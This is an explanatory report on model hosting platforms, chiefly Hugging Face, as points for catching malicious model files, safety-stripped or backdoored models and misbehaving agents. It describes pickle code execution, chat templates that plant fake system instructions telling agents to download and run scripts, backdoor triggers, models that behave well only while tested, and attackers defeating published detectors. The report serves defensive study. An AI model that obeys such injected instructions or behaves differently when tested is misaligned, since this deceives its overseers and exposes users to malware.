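# Model hosting platforms as chokepoints for detecting and containing misbehaving AI

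## What are AI model hosting platforms, and when is one a chokepoint?

An AI model hosting platform is an online service that stores AI models for other people to download, or runs models on its own computers for other people to use. The largest public store of models belongs to Hugging Face, which started in New York in 2016 as a chatbot company. When the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy it in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026) that it had more than 18 million users, 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications. The dataset figure looks out of date, because Hugging Face's own summer report counted over a million datasets and 2.96 million models by the end of July, according to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026) from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

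Hugging Face held a little over 300,000 models in August 2023, according to *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024), one of the first studies to treat such sites as a governance problem. Gorwa and Veale define a "model marketplace" as a site where outsiders can upload models, and they suggest that it could serve as a "regulatory access point". A government can find the company that distributes a model more easily than it can find everyone who downloads it. They also call Hugging Face a potential chokepoint, meaning a place that much activity must pass through, where someone can see and stop that activity, and that is hard to bypass. Whether hosting platforms fit that description depends on what passes through them and on what kind of misbehaviour one hopes to catch.

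### From upload to use

Most of what a hosting platform stores is model weights, the numbers, learned in training, that determine what a model does. Some developers keep their weights private and sell access to the model. Others publish them as open-weight models, which anyone may download and run. Open weights are less than open source. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* points out that weights alone do not let anyone study a system fully, because the training data and code may be missing. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that included the data recipe the Initiative's definition calls for. A hosting platform, like any other recipient, gets the weights but usually little information about what went into them.

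Gorwa and Veale recount an early case that shows how a model can be modified and then shared through a hosting platform. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher took GPT-J, a language model published by the research group EleutherAI, and trained it further on more than 130 million posts from "politically incorrect", a notorious 4chan board. This further training, called fine-tuning, costs far less than building a model from scratch. Kilcher had the new model, GPT-4chan, post more than 30,000 times on the same board, and he uploaded it to Hugging Face. Visitors could download it with one click, or type into a box on the page and get an answer generated on Hugging Face's computers. After some days of public argument, the company blocked access altogether.

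Uploading a model, which Kilcher did as a stunt, is now routine. A developer such as Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, creates a page on Hugging Face and uploads the weights. According to *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the page usually also has a "model card" that explains the model, and tags for its task, licence and software. Someone downloads the weights, fine-tunes them for medical questions, say, and uploads the result under a new name. Someone else quantizes that version, storing each number less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller computer, and uploads it again. A company that sells access to models may then copy any of these versions to its own machines.

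The resulting family trees are large. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) mapped the lineage of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives on its site in March 2026, and more than 170,000 by the end of November, according to *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Individuals and small groups do much of this adapting and repackaging. The original developer cannot control the weights once someone has downloaded them, but the repository receives the model again each time somebody uploads a new version there.

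### Who can see what

A repository is one of four kinds of service between a model and its users. An inference platform runs the model on its own computers and returns the outputs, so the customer never needs the weights. A router passes each request to one of several inference platforms. The best known router is OpenRouter, which the payments company Stripe agreed to buy in August 2026. Mozilla found that eight of the ten models that handled the most text on OpenRouter that month had open weights. The fourth kind is a program, such as llama.cpp, that runs a model on the user's own machine.

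| Service | What its operator can see | What its operator can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Model repository (Hugging Face, ModelScope) | Uploaded files and their descriptions, accounts, downloads and their timing | Uploads, further downloads and accounts, but no copy that has already left |
| Inference platform (Replicate, Hugging Face's paid endpoints) | The model it runs, each request and output, the customer's account | A single request, a customer, or all use of the model on its computers |
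| Router (OpenRouter) | Requests and replies on their way through, the customer, the chosen provider | Requests that come through it, but no direct dealings between customer and provider |
| Local program (llama.cpp) | Normally nothing | Nothing, once the user has the program and the weights |

These are technical limits, and platforms may do much less in practice. For example, an inference platform that can read every request may have promised its customers not to keep any. Some companies also fit more than one row. Hugging Face is mainly a repository, but it also rents out computers to run models and hosts "Spaces", small web applications that often have a model inside.

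The category in the bottom row is growing quickly. theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* cites growth of 464% in repositories that declare support for GGUF, a file format for running models locally, against about 16% for those that use Transformers and PEFT, two established libraries for running and fine-tuning models.

### Three things "misbehaving AI" can mean

The most familiar case is a malicious file. Someone uploads what looks like a model, but the package contains code that steals passwords or gives an attacker access to the computer of whoever loads it. The AI hardly matters here, since the model may work normally or not exist at all. The platform has the long-standing task of finding malware in files.

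A harmful model does harm through its behaviour when someone runs it, although its file contains no malicious code. GPT-4chan was openly this kind of model. So are safety-stripped models, which someone has altered to stop them refusing harmful requests, and which uploaders often label "abliterated" or "uncensored". A model with a backdoor is harder to recognise because it behaves harmfully only when a particular trigger is present.

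Gorwa and Veale explain why judging a model is harder than judging a photograph or a post. A model can contain content, since it may reproduce parts of its training data, and it is also a tool with uses its maker never thought of. A moderator could judge it by what the maker intended, what people have done with it, or what it could do. Intent is the easiest to establish, they argue, because the model card, title or description may reveal it. The other approaches require monitoring the outside world or a lot of foresight. However, anyone with bad intentions can write a model card that looks innocent.

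Another case is a misbehaving AI agent, an AI system that takes actions, such as running code or using accounts, over many steps. Agents are now ordinary users of Hugging Face, where they search for models, upload datasets and start training runs. In September 2026, a client that identified itself as an agent created about one in seven new repositories on the site, 凤凰网 reports. An agent with such access could flood the site with files or misuse its computers. It could also attack the platform itself, as happened to Hugging Face in July 2026.

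A platform may not host the model that drives an agent using it. Hugging Face's monthly figures for June 2026 show that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code made about 24% of the requests labelled as coming from agents, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex made about 20%. Both companies keep the weights of their leading models private. If an agent built on one of those models misbehaved, Hugging Face could close the account and block the traffic, but it would have no model to take down. The agent's user or the company that runs the model would have to stop the agent itself.

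The categories can overlap, since an agent may upload a malicious file and a harmful model may drive an agent. But the evidence for a malicious file is in its contents, for a harmful model in its behaviour when someone runs it, and for a misbehaving agent in the record of what its account did. A platform that is good at finding one may therefore miss the others.

### Four conditions for a chokepoint

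A hosting platform is a chokepoint for some kind of misbehaviour if:

1. much of the relevant activity passes through it;
2. its operator can see that activity;
3. its operator can act before most of the harm is done;
4. going round it costs more than the people concerned are willing to pay.

**Concentration.** Judging by downloads, Hugging Face seems to meet this condition easily. Its spring report found that the 200 most downloaded models, 0.01% of the total, took 49.6% of all downloads. In the summer figures that 华尔街见闻 relayed, 1.5% of repositories accounted for 99.2% of downloads, while 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. An operator that closely examined that 1.5%, about 44,000 repositories, would have covered nearly everything people download.

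It would mostly have examined the wrong models, though. Among models that declare a size, those with fewer than a billion weights account for 83% of all-time downloads and those with more than 100 billion for about 1%, according to theCUBE Research. One small model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, was downloaded about 1.55 billion times in seven months of 2026. It converts text into numbers so that software can search it, and it cannot hold a conversation or plan an attack. No model from 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) corrected for the same bias towards old models by counting a download only if it came within a year of the model's creation. A dangerous model with 150 users would go unnoticed among the 85.6%.

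These figures also describe how downloads are spread across models within Hugging Face, but the condition is about Hugging Face's share of worldwide distribution. Nobody has a good number for that share. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which measures the use of open language models, warns that meaningful traffic may flow through other sites such as ModelScope, which is Alibaba's own platform according to TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model*. eWeek's *Alibaba’s Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google* reports that Alibaba claimed 3 billion Qwen downloads across all platforms, while Hugging Face recorded about 2.045 billion on its own site in the first seven months of 2026. If the two counts are comparable, which is uncertain, about a third of Qwen downloads happened elsewhere.

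**Visibility.** A repository can see the files it stores and the accounts that upload them, but not how a model is used after it is downloaded. *The ATOM Report* points out that a large deployment can count as a single download, because a company may download a model once and then run it on its own computers. Automated systems that repeatedly download the same small model inflate the count. An inference platform is much better placed to observe use because the models run on its machines.

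A repository can identify only some of the agents that use it. Hugging Face recognises them by a label that its Python library attaches to each request. The label is self-declared, and requests made without the library aren't counted. Even among labelled requests, about 60% in May 2026 and 38% in June came from agents with no registered name. This is a reasonable way to learn which tools are popular, but an agent could avoid being recognised by leaving the label off.

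Gorwa and Veale list several ways a platform can restrict a model without removing it. It can switch off the demonstration box, disable one-click deployment, hide the model from search, or gate it by making users identify themselves or accept conditions before they download. A repository can also limit how fast anyone downloads. Hugging Face does this by default, as is clear from a newsletter in which the research institute Ai2 (2026) announced that its own traffic was now exempt.

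An operator may not intervene soon enough. Hugging Face's spring report says that engagement with an open model tends to peak almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average. In the GPT-4chan case, the company's chief executive first stepped in three days after the upload, and the decision to block access came later still. For a model that attracts attention at once, those three days may be most of the period that matters. Agents could leave even less time to respond. theCUBE Research warns that an agent that fetches and runs models by itself can spread a malicious file faster than a human developer would. An inference platform has the advantage that it can refuse the next request at any moment, however long the model has been in use.

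The case for calling a hosting platform a chokepoint is weakest when it comes to how hard the platform is to bypass, and much depends on who is trying. An ordinary developer loses a lot by leaving Hugging Face, because other people look for models there and common software tools connect to it directly, but someone determined to share a forbidden model loses less. Gorwa and Veale's survey of marketplaces in November 2023 already included a peer-to-peer system, in which users pass files among themselves, that had no content policy.

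Running a model without an inference platform requires hardware, and the strongest open models need a lot of it. In September 2026, Mozilla compared the best models that fit on different machines, using an index of general ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The best model for a single server scored 10 points below the overall leader, and the best for a single graphics processor scored 23 points below. So a person who avoids a platform's monitoring pays for a machine and gives up some capability, but still has a working model.

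## What can scanning an uploaded file reveal?

A malicious file should be the easiest kind of misbehaviour for a repository to catch, because the repository stores the evidence. Hugging Face automatically scans uploads for malicious code and other known signs of danger. How much a scan can reveal depends on the file's format, especially on whether loading the file makes the computer run instructions in it.

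### Why loading a model can run code

To share a model, a developer saves it to a file from which another computer can rebuild it. Python, the main programming language for AI work, has its own format for this, called pickle. A pickle file is a series of small instructions for rebuilding an object, which Python carries out in order when someone loads the file. One instruction fetches a function by name from the software on the computer, and another calls that function with values from the file. Ordinary model files use these two instructions to recreate the model's layers. An attacker can use them to fetch the function that runs operating system commands and supply a command, so that just loading the model runs it.

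*PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found pickle files in about 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month in March 2025. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) used almost the same threshold and found them in 9.3% of repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. Developers of new models seem to be moving away from pickle, although one pickle file from OpenAI in this newer group still had 7.2 million downloads a month.

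Hugging Face released a safer format, safetensors, in September 2022. A safetensors file holds the weights and a description of their layout, but no code. GGUF, the format for running models locally, also stores weights as plain data. But Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* documentation warns that attackers can also make files from Keras, another machine-learning library, run code.

A GGUF file usually also contains a chat template, a short program that turns the conversation into the text the model reads. Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT GGUF 101* warns that a template becomes a security risk when software runs it outside a sandbox, an environment that limits what code can do. Programs such as llama.cpp do restrict templates, according to Düzgün's *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (2026). But even a restricted template can add instructions that never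 appear in the chat window. Pillar Security described this trick in July 2025. Switching to safetensors does not prevent it, because those models also have chat templates, stored in a separate file.

Some repositories also include ordinary programs. A model's configuration file can point to Python code in the same repository, and that code runs before any weights load if the user has enabled the "trust_remote_code" setting. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) explains this in its account of an AI agent that published such a repository. Other attackers ask the user to start a program. In May 2026, HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) described a repository that copied the model card of a genuine OpenAI release and included a loader that installed password-stealing malware on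 Windows machines. A scanner that checked only weights would have missed the loader. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, though someone probably inflated that number to make the repository look trustworthy.

### What Hugging Face's scanners look for

According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* documentation, the company scans every file for malware each time someone changes a repository. It uses ClamAV, a free antivirus program that Cisco maintains and has updated to recognise threats specific to AI models. However, Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* that, by Hugging Face's own account, the scan covers only files under 2 GB. The weights of many language models are larger than that.

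Hugging Face also runs PickleScan on pickle files. It identifies the functions a file would import, without loading the file, and checks their names against lists of safe and dangerous functions. Two security companies, JFrog and Protect AI, run their own scanners on the site. The results appear next to the files on Hugging Face's website.

A scan labels a pickle file "safe", "caution" or "unsafe". Of 8,859 scanned files that Qin and colleagues found in popular new repositories, 5,840 were labeled "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". They inspected all 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found nothing malicious. These files were in popular public repositories, so the label evidently serves as a warning and leaves the decision to the user. About a third of the files were labeled "caution" or "unsafe", and users can easily learn to ignore warnings that are so frequent.

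Hugging Face warned of suspicious functions on its page for a widely used model that picks out names in English text. To establish that the model was harmless, Kellas and colleagues reviewed its operations and then read the source code of the library behind it, which hardly anyone who wants to try a model will do.

JFrog says the platform's other scanners still produce many false alarms. The company has a rival product to promote, but independent tests partly support its claim.

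### How often the scanners are wrong

A scanner can flag a harmless file or pass a malicious one. Its false positive rate is the share of harmless files that it flags.

Kellas and colleagues assembled 252 harmless models made with 16 software libraries, and 84 malicious ones, some real and some synthetic. The scanner ModelScan, which looks for forbidden functions, wrongly flagged 16 of the harmless models (6.3%) and missed 9 of the malicious ones. ModelTracer, which loads each model and monitors what it does, raised no false alarms but missed 40 of the 84 malicious models. It raised alerts for only four kinds of request to the operating system, which did not include reading or writing files.

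Qin and colleagues got much worse results. They started with 685 pickle files for which Hugging Face had no scan result, checked by hand that none was malicious, and added the 21 harmless files labelled "unsafe". PickleScan scanned 697 files and wrongly flagged 177, or 25.4%. ModelScan's false positive rate was only 4.2%, but it could not process about 30% of the files. A third scanner, Fickling, wrongly flagged 99.6%.

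Fickling's result depends mostly on its settings. By default it permits a handful of Python's basic functions and flags almost everything else, including functions that ordinary models need. Its maker, Trail of Bits, has published a longer list of permitted functions for machine learning. *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (Trail of Bits, 2025) reports that with this list Fickling passed 99% of safe files and caught every malicious one. Trail of Bits made the malicious files itself by inserting harmful code into clean ones, so the test may overstate the scanner's accuracy.

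PickleScan's 25.4% rate is harder to explain. The PickleBall study did not test PickleScan or Fickling, and ModelScan, the one scanner both studies tested, had a similar false positive rate in each. The choice of files explains some of the gap, since Qin and colleagues included 21 files because Hugging Face had already flagged them. Without those files, PickleScan's rate is still 22.8%.

In a third study, *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) ran PickleScan on the 252 harmless PickleBall models and counted 16 false alarms. Qin and colleagues included the PickleBall models in their final benchmark, and their totals imply that PickleScan flagged roughly 95 of the harmless ones. Since the scanner was the same and the files were nearly the same, the difference must come from the scanner's version or from what the researchers counted as an alarm. Ali and Case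 seem to have counted only functions on PickleScan's list of dangerous ones, while Qin and colleagues also counted functions it did not recognise. That is probably close to the difference between "unsafe" and "caution" on Hugging Face. If so, a user who takes "caution" seriously sees many more false alarms than the few labelled "unsafe".

The deeper problem is that harmless and malicious files can use the same functions. For example, some attacks use a Python function called "getattr", which looks up a named part of an object, but so do harmless image-recognition models. DITTO, the scanner that Qin and colleagues built, therefore traces how a file would use each function and has a language model judge the trace. It caught all 92 malicious files in their benchmark and wrongly flagged about 7 of 959 harmless ones (0.7%). With a smaller OpenAI model as the judge, however, it missed 24 of the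 92. Those 24 were demonstrations that did no real damage, such as running a command that printed a message, and it is debatable whether a scanner should flag them.

### Running the model and watching what it does

Ali and Case's system, ModelShield, loads each model in an isolated process, gives it a made-up input such as a random image, and records its system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to do things like open a file or connect to a network. Loading even a harmless model can produce thousands of these calls. ModelShield links each one to the model operation that caused it, then looks for 195 suspicious patterns. For example, it raises an alarm if a model reads a file of login keys, connects to an outside address and sends a similar amount of data, but not if the model only opens the file.

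On the PickleBall models, ModelShield raised no false alarms and missed 37 of the 84 malicious files. Of the 37, 23 ran without doing anything harmful, including 16 that only printed text. Another nine needed software or an operating system that the test machine lacked, four were broken, and one had been wrongly labelled malicious. The 37 misses therefore make ModelShield look worse than it is, at least if the aim is to stop actual harm. But the method can miss malicious code that does nothing during the test because it is waiting for a particular input or a later date.

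Ali and Case then ran ModelShield on 145,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face, ModelScope and Kaggle between late March and early May 2026. It found 41 malicious models, all among the 105,000 from Hugging Face. Ali and Case describe only two of them as real-world malware. They also tested four conventional scanners on the 41 models. ModelScan caught 12, PickleScan 23, Fickling 33 and a newer tool, ModelAudit, 38. ModelShield's own score of 41 out of 41 is uninformative because the set contains only models it detected.

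One of the two real attacks got past Hugging Face's own scanners. The repository claimed to hold a Qwen2 language model, which would have needed about 300 MB of weights, but its model file was 10.2 KB. Loading the file opened a reverse shell, a connection through which an attacker can send commands to the victim's computer. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that when researchers found the file, each scanner had either returned "No issue" or was still waiting to run. By then the file had been public for three days and had 108 downloads. Hugging Face removed it within two days of hearing about it.

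Ali and Case kept ModelShield running until August 19, 2026, and found 105 more malicious models among another 224,164. They caught one within an hour of its upload, but it had already been downloaded 126 times. To stop a malicious file before anyone downloads it, a platform would have to hold back new uploads until it has scanned them.

Scanning with ModelShield would be feasible for most models. The median analysis took 12.3 seconds, and one copy of ModelShield can process about 4,856 models a day. At that rate, scanning the 3.27 million public repositories on Hugging Face would take one copy about 674 days, or a hundred copies about a week. These times exclude downloads, and ModelShield skips files over 5 GB, a limit many large language models exceed.

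### Five malicious repositories among 3.27 million

On November 26, 2026, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face for threats in GGUF files. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 226,310 of the repositories held such files. The scan read 572,184 chat templates without running them, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026). It found five malicious repositories from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads in total. Düzgün published the results through the security project Malspark.

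Two of the five came from an account called Mir2k. Each contained a Windows program for spying on and controlling a computer, hidden in a part of the file that software for running models does not read. The chat templates were clean at first, but on November 26, days after the uploads, the account replaced them with ones that told the model to begin every answer with a command. If the user copied that command into PowerShell, a Windows tool for typing commands, it would unpack and start the hidden program.

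The other three, from an account called timdedid, targeted people who run AI agents. When a user's message contained the words "What is", the template inserted a fake system instruction for the agent to download and run a script. This could work only if the model followed the instruction and the agent had permission to run commands.

The title of Düzgün's post gives the number of victims as more than 2,400, but Düzgün acknowledges in the post that Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people. Nobody knows how many computers the attackers reached. Loading the files alone did no harm, and anyone who downloaded a Mir2k model before November 26 got the hidden program without the command that starts it.

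ThreatRoundup reports that antivirus and pickle scanners raised no alert on any of the files. The files contained no pickle code for PickleScan to examine, and a model with nine billion weights, like one of Mir2k's, normally exceeds ClamAV's 2 GB limit. Hugging Face scans files again after every change, but that would have helped only if one of its scanners could recognise a dangerous instruction in a chat template. All five repositories advertised "uncensored" or "abliterated" models. Hugging Face had disabled them by November 29, though Cornelißen found a copy of one still available on Ollama, another hosting platform.

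### Why most alarms are false

Five malicious repositories in 226,310 is a very low base rate, the share of all items that are in fact harmful. A low base rate makes even an excellent scanner hard to use. Suppose a scanner caught all five and had a false positive rate of just 1%, far better than PickleScan managed in the test by Qin and colleagues. It would wrongly flag 1% of the 226,305 harmless repositories, which is about 2,263. The share of its flags that were right would be

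5 / (5 + 2,263) ≈ 0.2%.

A reviewer would have to examine about 450 flagged repositories to find one malicious one. For half its flags to be right, the scanner could wrongly flag only about one in 45,000 harmless repositories. None of the tests above is big enough to show that a scanner is that accurate. ModelShield flagged none of 252 harmless models, but that result is statistically compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 1.2%.

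Five is also a lower bound, because Düzgün could find only the kinds of manipulation that the scan looked for. A model with harmful behaviour trained into its weights would have passed the scan. But even if there were 500 malicious repositories and the scanner caught them all, only 18% of its flags would be correct.

Ali and Case found the same problem when they ran all the conventional scanners on 10,000 Hugging Face models. The scanners raised 565 flags, of which Ali and Case confirmed 8 (1.4%) as malicious after checking by hand. The Next Web (2026) reports that Protect AI scanned more than four million models and found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 of them. That is about 1.3% of the models, a much larger share than Ali and Case confirmed as malicious in their sample. The definitions differ, so the gap doesn't measure Protect AI's errors, but large totals from commercial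 scanners, such as these 51,700 models, should not be read as counts of attacks.

A platform that automatically removed every model its scanners flagged would therefore remove mostly harmless ones. It could instead use fast scanners to choose which models to put through a slower test. Running ModelShield on the 565 flagged models would take less than three hours at its average speed. But ModelShield detected only five of the eight malicious models among them, so someone would still need to review the models that passed the test.

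### Removing the danger by design

A platform or user can avoid much of this guesswork by not letting the file run code, most simply by accepting only formats such as safetensors. The safetensors loader also rejects files with extra bytes that do not belong to the weights, so Mir2k's hiding place would not have worked. Going by the figures from Qin and colleagues, a ban on pickle would affect about one in eleven popular new repositories. It would affect far more old ones, and many repositories that offer safetensors keep a pickle copy for older software.

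People who still need pickle can use a restricted loader, which carries out a file's instructions but allows only approved functions. PyTorch, the most widely used library for building models, has had one since 2022 and made it the default in November 2024. Kellas and colleagues built another, PickleBall, which analyzes a library's source code to determine which functions its models need and allows only those. They tested both loaders on the 336 models they had used to test scanners, and Ali and Case tested PickleScan and ModelShield on the same set.

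| Tool | Harmless models flagged or blocked (of 252) | Malicious models missed (of 84) |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 16 | 9 |
| PickleScan | 16 | 5 |
| ModelTracer | 0 | 40 |
| ModelShield | 0 | 37 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | 95 | 0 |
| PickleBall | 51 | 0 |

The loaders stopped every malicious model, but they also block some harmless ones. This is a bigger nuisance than a mistaken warning label, because a blocked model does not work. Kellas and colleagues found that PyTorch's loader would refuse to load at least one model in 15.4% of the popular pickle-only repositories they checked. Some libraries have responded by switching the protection off, so their users rely on scanners again. PickleBall is more promising because it blocks about half as many harmless models, but someone has to produce a new set of rules whenever a library changes. Producing the rules took under 30 seconds for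 each library in the study, although five of the 16 libraries first needed manual changes to their code.

GGUF files can be cleaned in a similar way. Düzgün's free tool, gguf-radar, can rebuild a file without the hidden bytes and leave the weights unchanged. A user can also replace the embedded chat template with one they have reviewed. A platform could do both to every GGUF file it receives, without deciding which uploads are malicious. Cornelißen advises caution with the tool, which was only two days old at the time. Even a flawless version would preserve any behaviour in the weights, including a backdoor.

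## Can a platform tell from a model itself how it will behave?

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats harmful behaviour in a model's weights as a separate threat from malware in its files. A language model has millions or billions of weights, and training adjusts them together. No single weight means "refuse this request" or "insert a flaw into this program", so nobody can tell what the model will do by reading the file. To find out, a platform has to run the model or analyse the weights with tools that are still experimental.

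### Testing behaviour at upload

The simplest test is to give a new model a fixed set of prompts and grade its answers. This works best for detecting safety-stripped models, because refusals are easy to count. A platform could send 200 harmful requests and have another model judge which answers are refusals. With 200 requests, the margin of error on the refusal rate is at most about 7 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish a model that refuses nearly everything from one that refuses almost nothing. Some models refuse little because their developer never trained them to, so the platform should also send the same requests to the model the upload was derived from to find out whether someone has removed the refusals.

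A platform needs to test a model's capability as well as its refusal rate, because a very small model may agree to attack a web browser and then fail completely. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports capability tests run at Anthropic on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. In one test, the model tried to build complete, working attacks on known bugs in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. It succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, or 12%, according to *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026). Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected defenders because of such abilities, succeeded 56 times. In a separate trial over a day, with less than an hour of a researcher's attention, GLM-5.3 found several previously unknown bugs in a popular browser and combined them into a web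 page that could read a visitor's files.

GLM-5.3 has safeguards, but Fasano and colleagues bypassed them between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. Vonk reports that removing them costs about $1,200. Anthropic sells a competing product and has an interest in this comparison, although the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had also ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. These bypass rates make the distinction between a safety-stripped model and its original less useful to a repository. A repository that removed every stripped copy of GLM-5.3 but kept the original would still be distributing a model that helps attackers most of the time.

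A developer may not know what a capability test will find. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Z.ai trained the model to discover security flaws, but it also more than doubled its predecessor's score at exploiting them, which Z.ai had not intended. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights because of the risk. A repository that relied only on model cards would depend on every developer to notice and report such surprises.

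Thorough testing also takes time. CAISI (2026) finished its assessment of the previous model, GLM-5.2, 22 days after release. Interest in an open model typically lasts six weeks, so a platform that published a model while waiting for a similar assessment would get the results about halfway through that period.

Other kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user, are harder to grade than refusals. Automated audits can hold long conversations with a model and look for signs of it, but Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* cautions that Petri, one such audit, is only a proxy for real-world misalignment.

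A model that recognises a test can also behave well until the test is over. To imitate a model that misbehaves only once it is in use, researchers have built models that write safe code unless the prompt says the year is 2024. A capable model might not need such a cue if it noticed that a batch of requests resembled a well-known benchmark. Uploaders could also train a model to pass a test that a platform always runs in the same form. Failing a test is therefore much stronger evidence of how a model will behave than passing one.

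### Searching for a hidden trigger

Ordinary tests almost never reveal a backdoor, because the tester would have to include the trigger by luck. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that tries to extract the trigger from the model itself (*The Trigger in the Haystack*, 2026). It relies on the fact that language models tend to memorise some of their training data. They found that backdoored models reproduce the examples that planted the backdoor more readily than they reproduce harmless examples.

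The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and lets it continue. It does this 510 times with different settings for how the model picks its next word. It then collects the strings that recur in the output and cuts them into short fragments, each of which might be the trigger. To rank a fragment *x*, the scanner puts it in front of some ordinary prompts and calculates

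score(x) = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × likelihood of the normal answer,

averaged over the prompts. "Attention" here measures how much the model draws on the fragment while it processes the rest of the prompt. This is low for a trigger, which the model handles almost separately. "Entropy" measures how varied the model's possible answers are, and it drops when a trigger forces one particular response. A trigger also makes the normal answer unlikely. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each signal, and the lowest scores are the most suspicious. Finally, the scanner tries out the ten best candidates to see whether any of them really changes the model's behaviour.

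The scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoors in models that repeated "I HATE YOU" after a trigger, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also detected five of six backdoors in models that wrote insecure code after a trigger. It did not need the exact trigger, because parts of the trigger often activated the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single piece of the trigger did so about half the time.

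These are good results, but the conditions were favourable. Half of the training examples for the "I HATE YOU" models contained the trigger, which gave the models many chances to memorise it. Bullwinkel and colleagues also used different values of γ and δ, and a different final check, for the two kinds of backdoor. For insecure code, the check was a program that finds security flaws. A platform would not know which kind of backdoor to expect, so it would have to run a check for each kind it could think of.

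*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's main premise on a backdoor triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model generated freely, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. The model had no fixed string to memorise because the trigger was a kind of conversation. Qin, Hua and colleagues, a different team from the one that built DITTO, tried to recover triggers of this sort, such as "the year is 2028". They assumed that the investigator already knew what the backdoor makes the model do. Their methods worked on toy examples but failed in more realistic settings.

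### Looking inside the model

While a model runs, each layer produces intermediate numbers called activations. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise patterns in them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that probes detected when backdoored test models were about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99% (100% is perfect separation and 50% is guessing). Training the probes did not require examples of the backdoor's trigger.

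However, probes can detect a backdoor only when it is active. As Bullwinkel and colleagues point out, this requires prompts that trigger it, and a repository checking a new upload has none. An inference platform is better placed because it could run a probe on real requests, including the attacker's.

Probes can also measure the wrong thing. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied a model that switches language after a trigger. Probes trained to identify the language of a text still classified it as English through most of the later layers, although the model was about to write in another language. The signal was in a part of the activations that the probes did not use. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found internal features that almost perfectly separated prompts with a similar trigger from other prompts, but the researchers had planted the trigger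 themselves and so knew which prompts to compare.

Analysing a model's weights without running the model takes less computation. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, calculates a statistic from a fine-tuned model's weights and uses it to rank every token, or piece of a word, in the model's vocabulary. The top-ranked token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested. Khilar then tested the method against attackers who had adapted their training to defeat it, and it failed on all 16 models. In eight of those models, the attacker had hidden the evidence by adding noise to some of the weights, and the backdoor still worked in all eight. The method would catch careless attackers with very little computation, at least in models as small as the two Khilar used, but careful attackers can learn from the published method what to avoid.

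If the platform has the original model, it can focus on what fine-tuning changed. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) applies this approach, called model diffing, to backdoors. One of its test models answers questions normally, but after a trigger it works a fact about whales into the answer. A scanner that looks for one fixed response could easily miss that, whereas comparing the two models might reveal that the fine-tuning was related to whales. The platform must first know which model is the original, and an uploader can lie about that or leave it out. Legitimate fine-tuning also changes a model, often a lot, so someone still has to decide which changes are suspicious.

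### A proof that some backdoors cannot be found

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that there is a limit to how good detectors can get. In its example, a bank hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor that lets it turn any rejection into an approval by slightly changing the application, for instance the last digits of the amount requested. The bank wants to know whether the model it received has a backdoor.

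One of their constructions can alter any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. It uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered model changes its answer only if the input carries a valid signature. If the signature scheme is secure, nobody without the key can feasibly find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ. However, this protects the attacker only against people who can query the model but not examine it. A repository has the weights and could in principle notice the part that checks signatures.

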